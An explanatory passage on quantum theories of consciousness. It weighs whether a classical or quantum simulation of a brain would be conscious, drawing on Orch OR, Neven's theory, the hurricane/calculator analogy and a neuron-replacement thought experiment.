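Sandberg and Bostrom write that a full quantum simulation of every particle in a brain would plausibly be enough even if quantum theories of the mind are correct. Such a simulation would reproduce the brain's behaviour if the relevant physics is computable. The claim that it would also reproduce consciousness also assumes that different physical processes can produce the same experience, which someone who thinks consciousness requires quantum effects may reject.

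Chandaria and colleagues explain the disagreement with two examples. A simulated hurricane makes nothing wet, because wetness depends on water, but a simulated calculator does add, because addition depends only on the relations between inputs and outputs. If consciousness is like wetness, a program that lists the amplitudes of a quantum state doesn't produce experience, however accurate the list is. The chip stores each amplitude as ordinary bits, and no part of it has to be in the superposition the amplitudes describe. If consciousness is like addition, the simulation is enough, so consciousness has no special quantum requirement.

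A quantum computer running the simulation would have real superpositions, but whether they are the right kind depends on the theory. In Orch OR, a superposition has to displace enough mass to collapse under its own gravity. A qubit made from the spin of a nucleus displaces almost none, so a quantum computer could reproduce all the calculations in a microtubule without the collapse that supposedly produces experience. Neven's theory, by contrast, has to explain why the superpositions that electrons form in an ordinary transistor don't make a laptop conscious.

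In one version of the claim that quantum processes matter to consciousness but not to performance, the quantum process has no effect on behaviour, even in people. It would then have no influence on what people say about their experiences, so their reports could not be evidence for it. Chandaria and colleagues exclude theories in which experience has no effects, because no investigation could discover which systems have it.

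The other version, which is easier to defend, holds that the quantum process affects behaviour in people but that a classical process could do the same job in a machine. Experiments on brains could then look for the quantum process and its effects, but they could not show that a classical substitute lacks experience. Aaronson also mentions a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. The person would go on describing pains and colours as before. According to this version, those descriptions would at some point become false, and neither the person's behaviour nor their testimony would reveal when.
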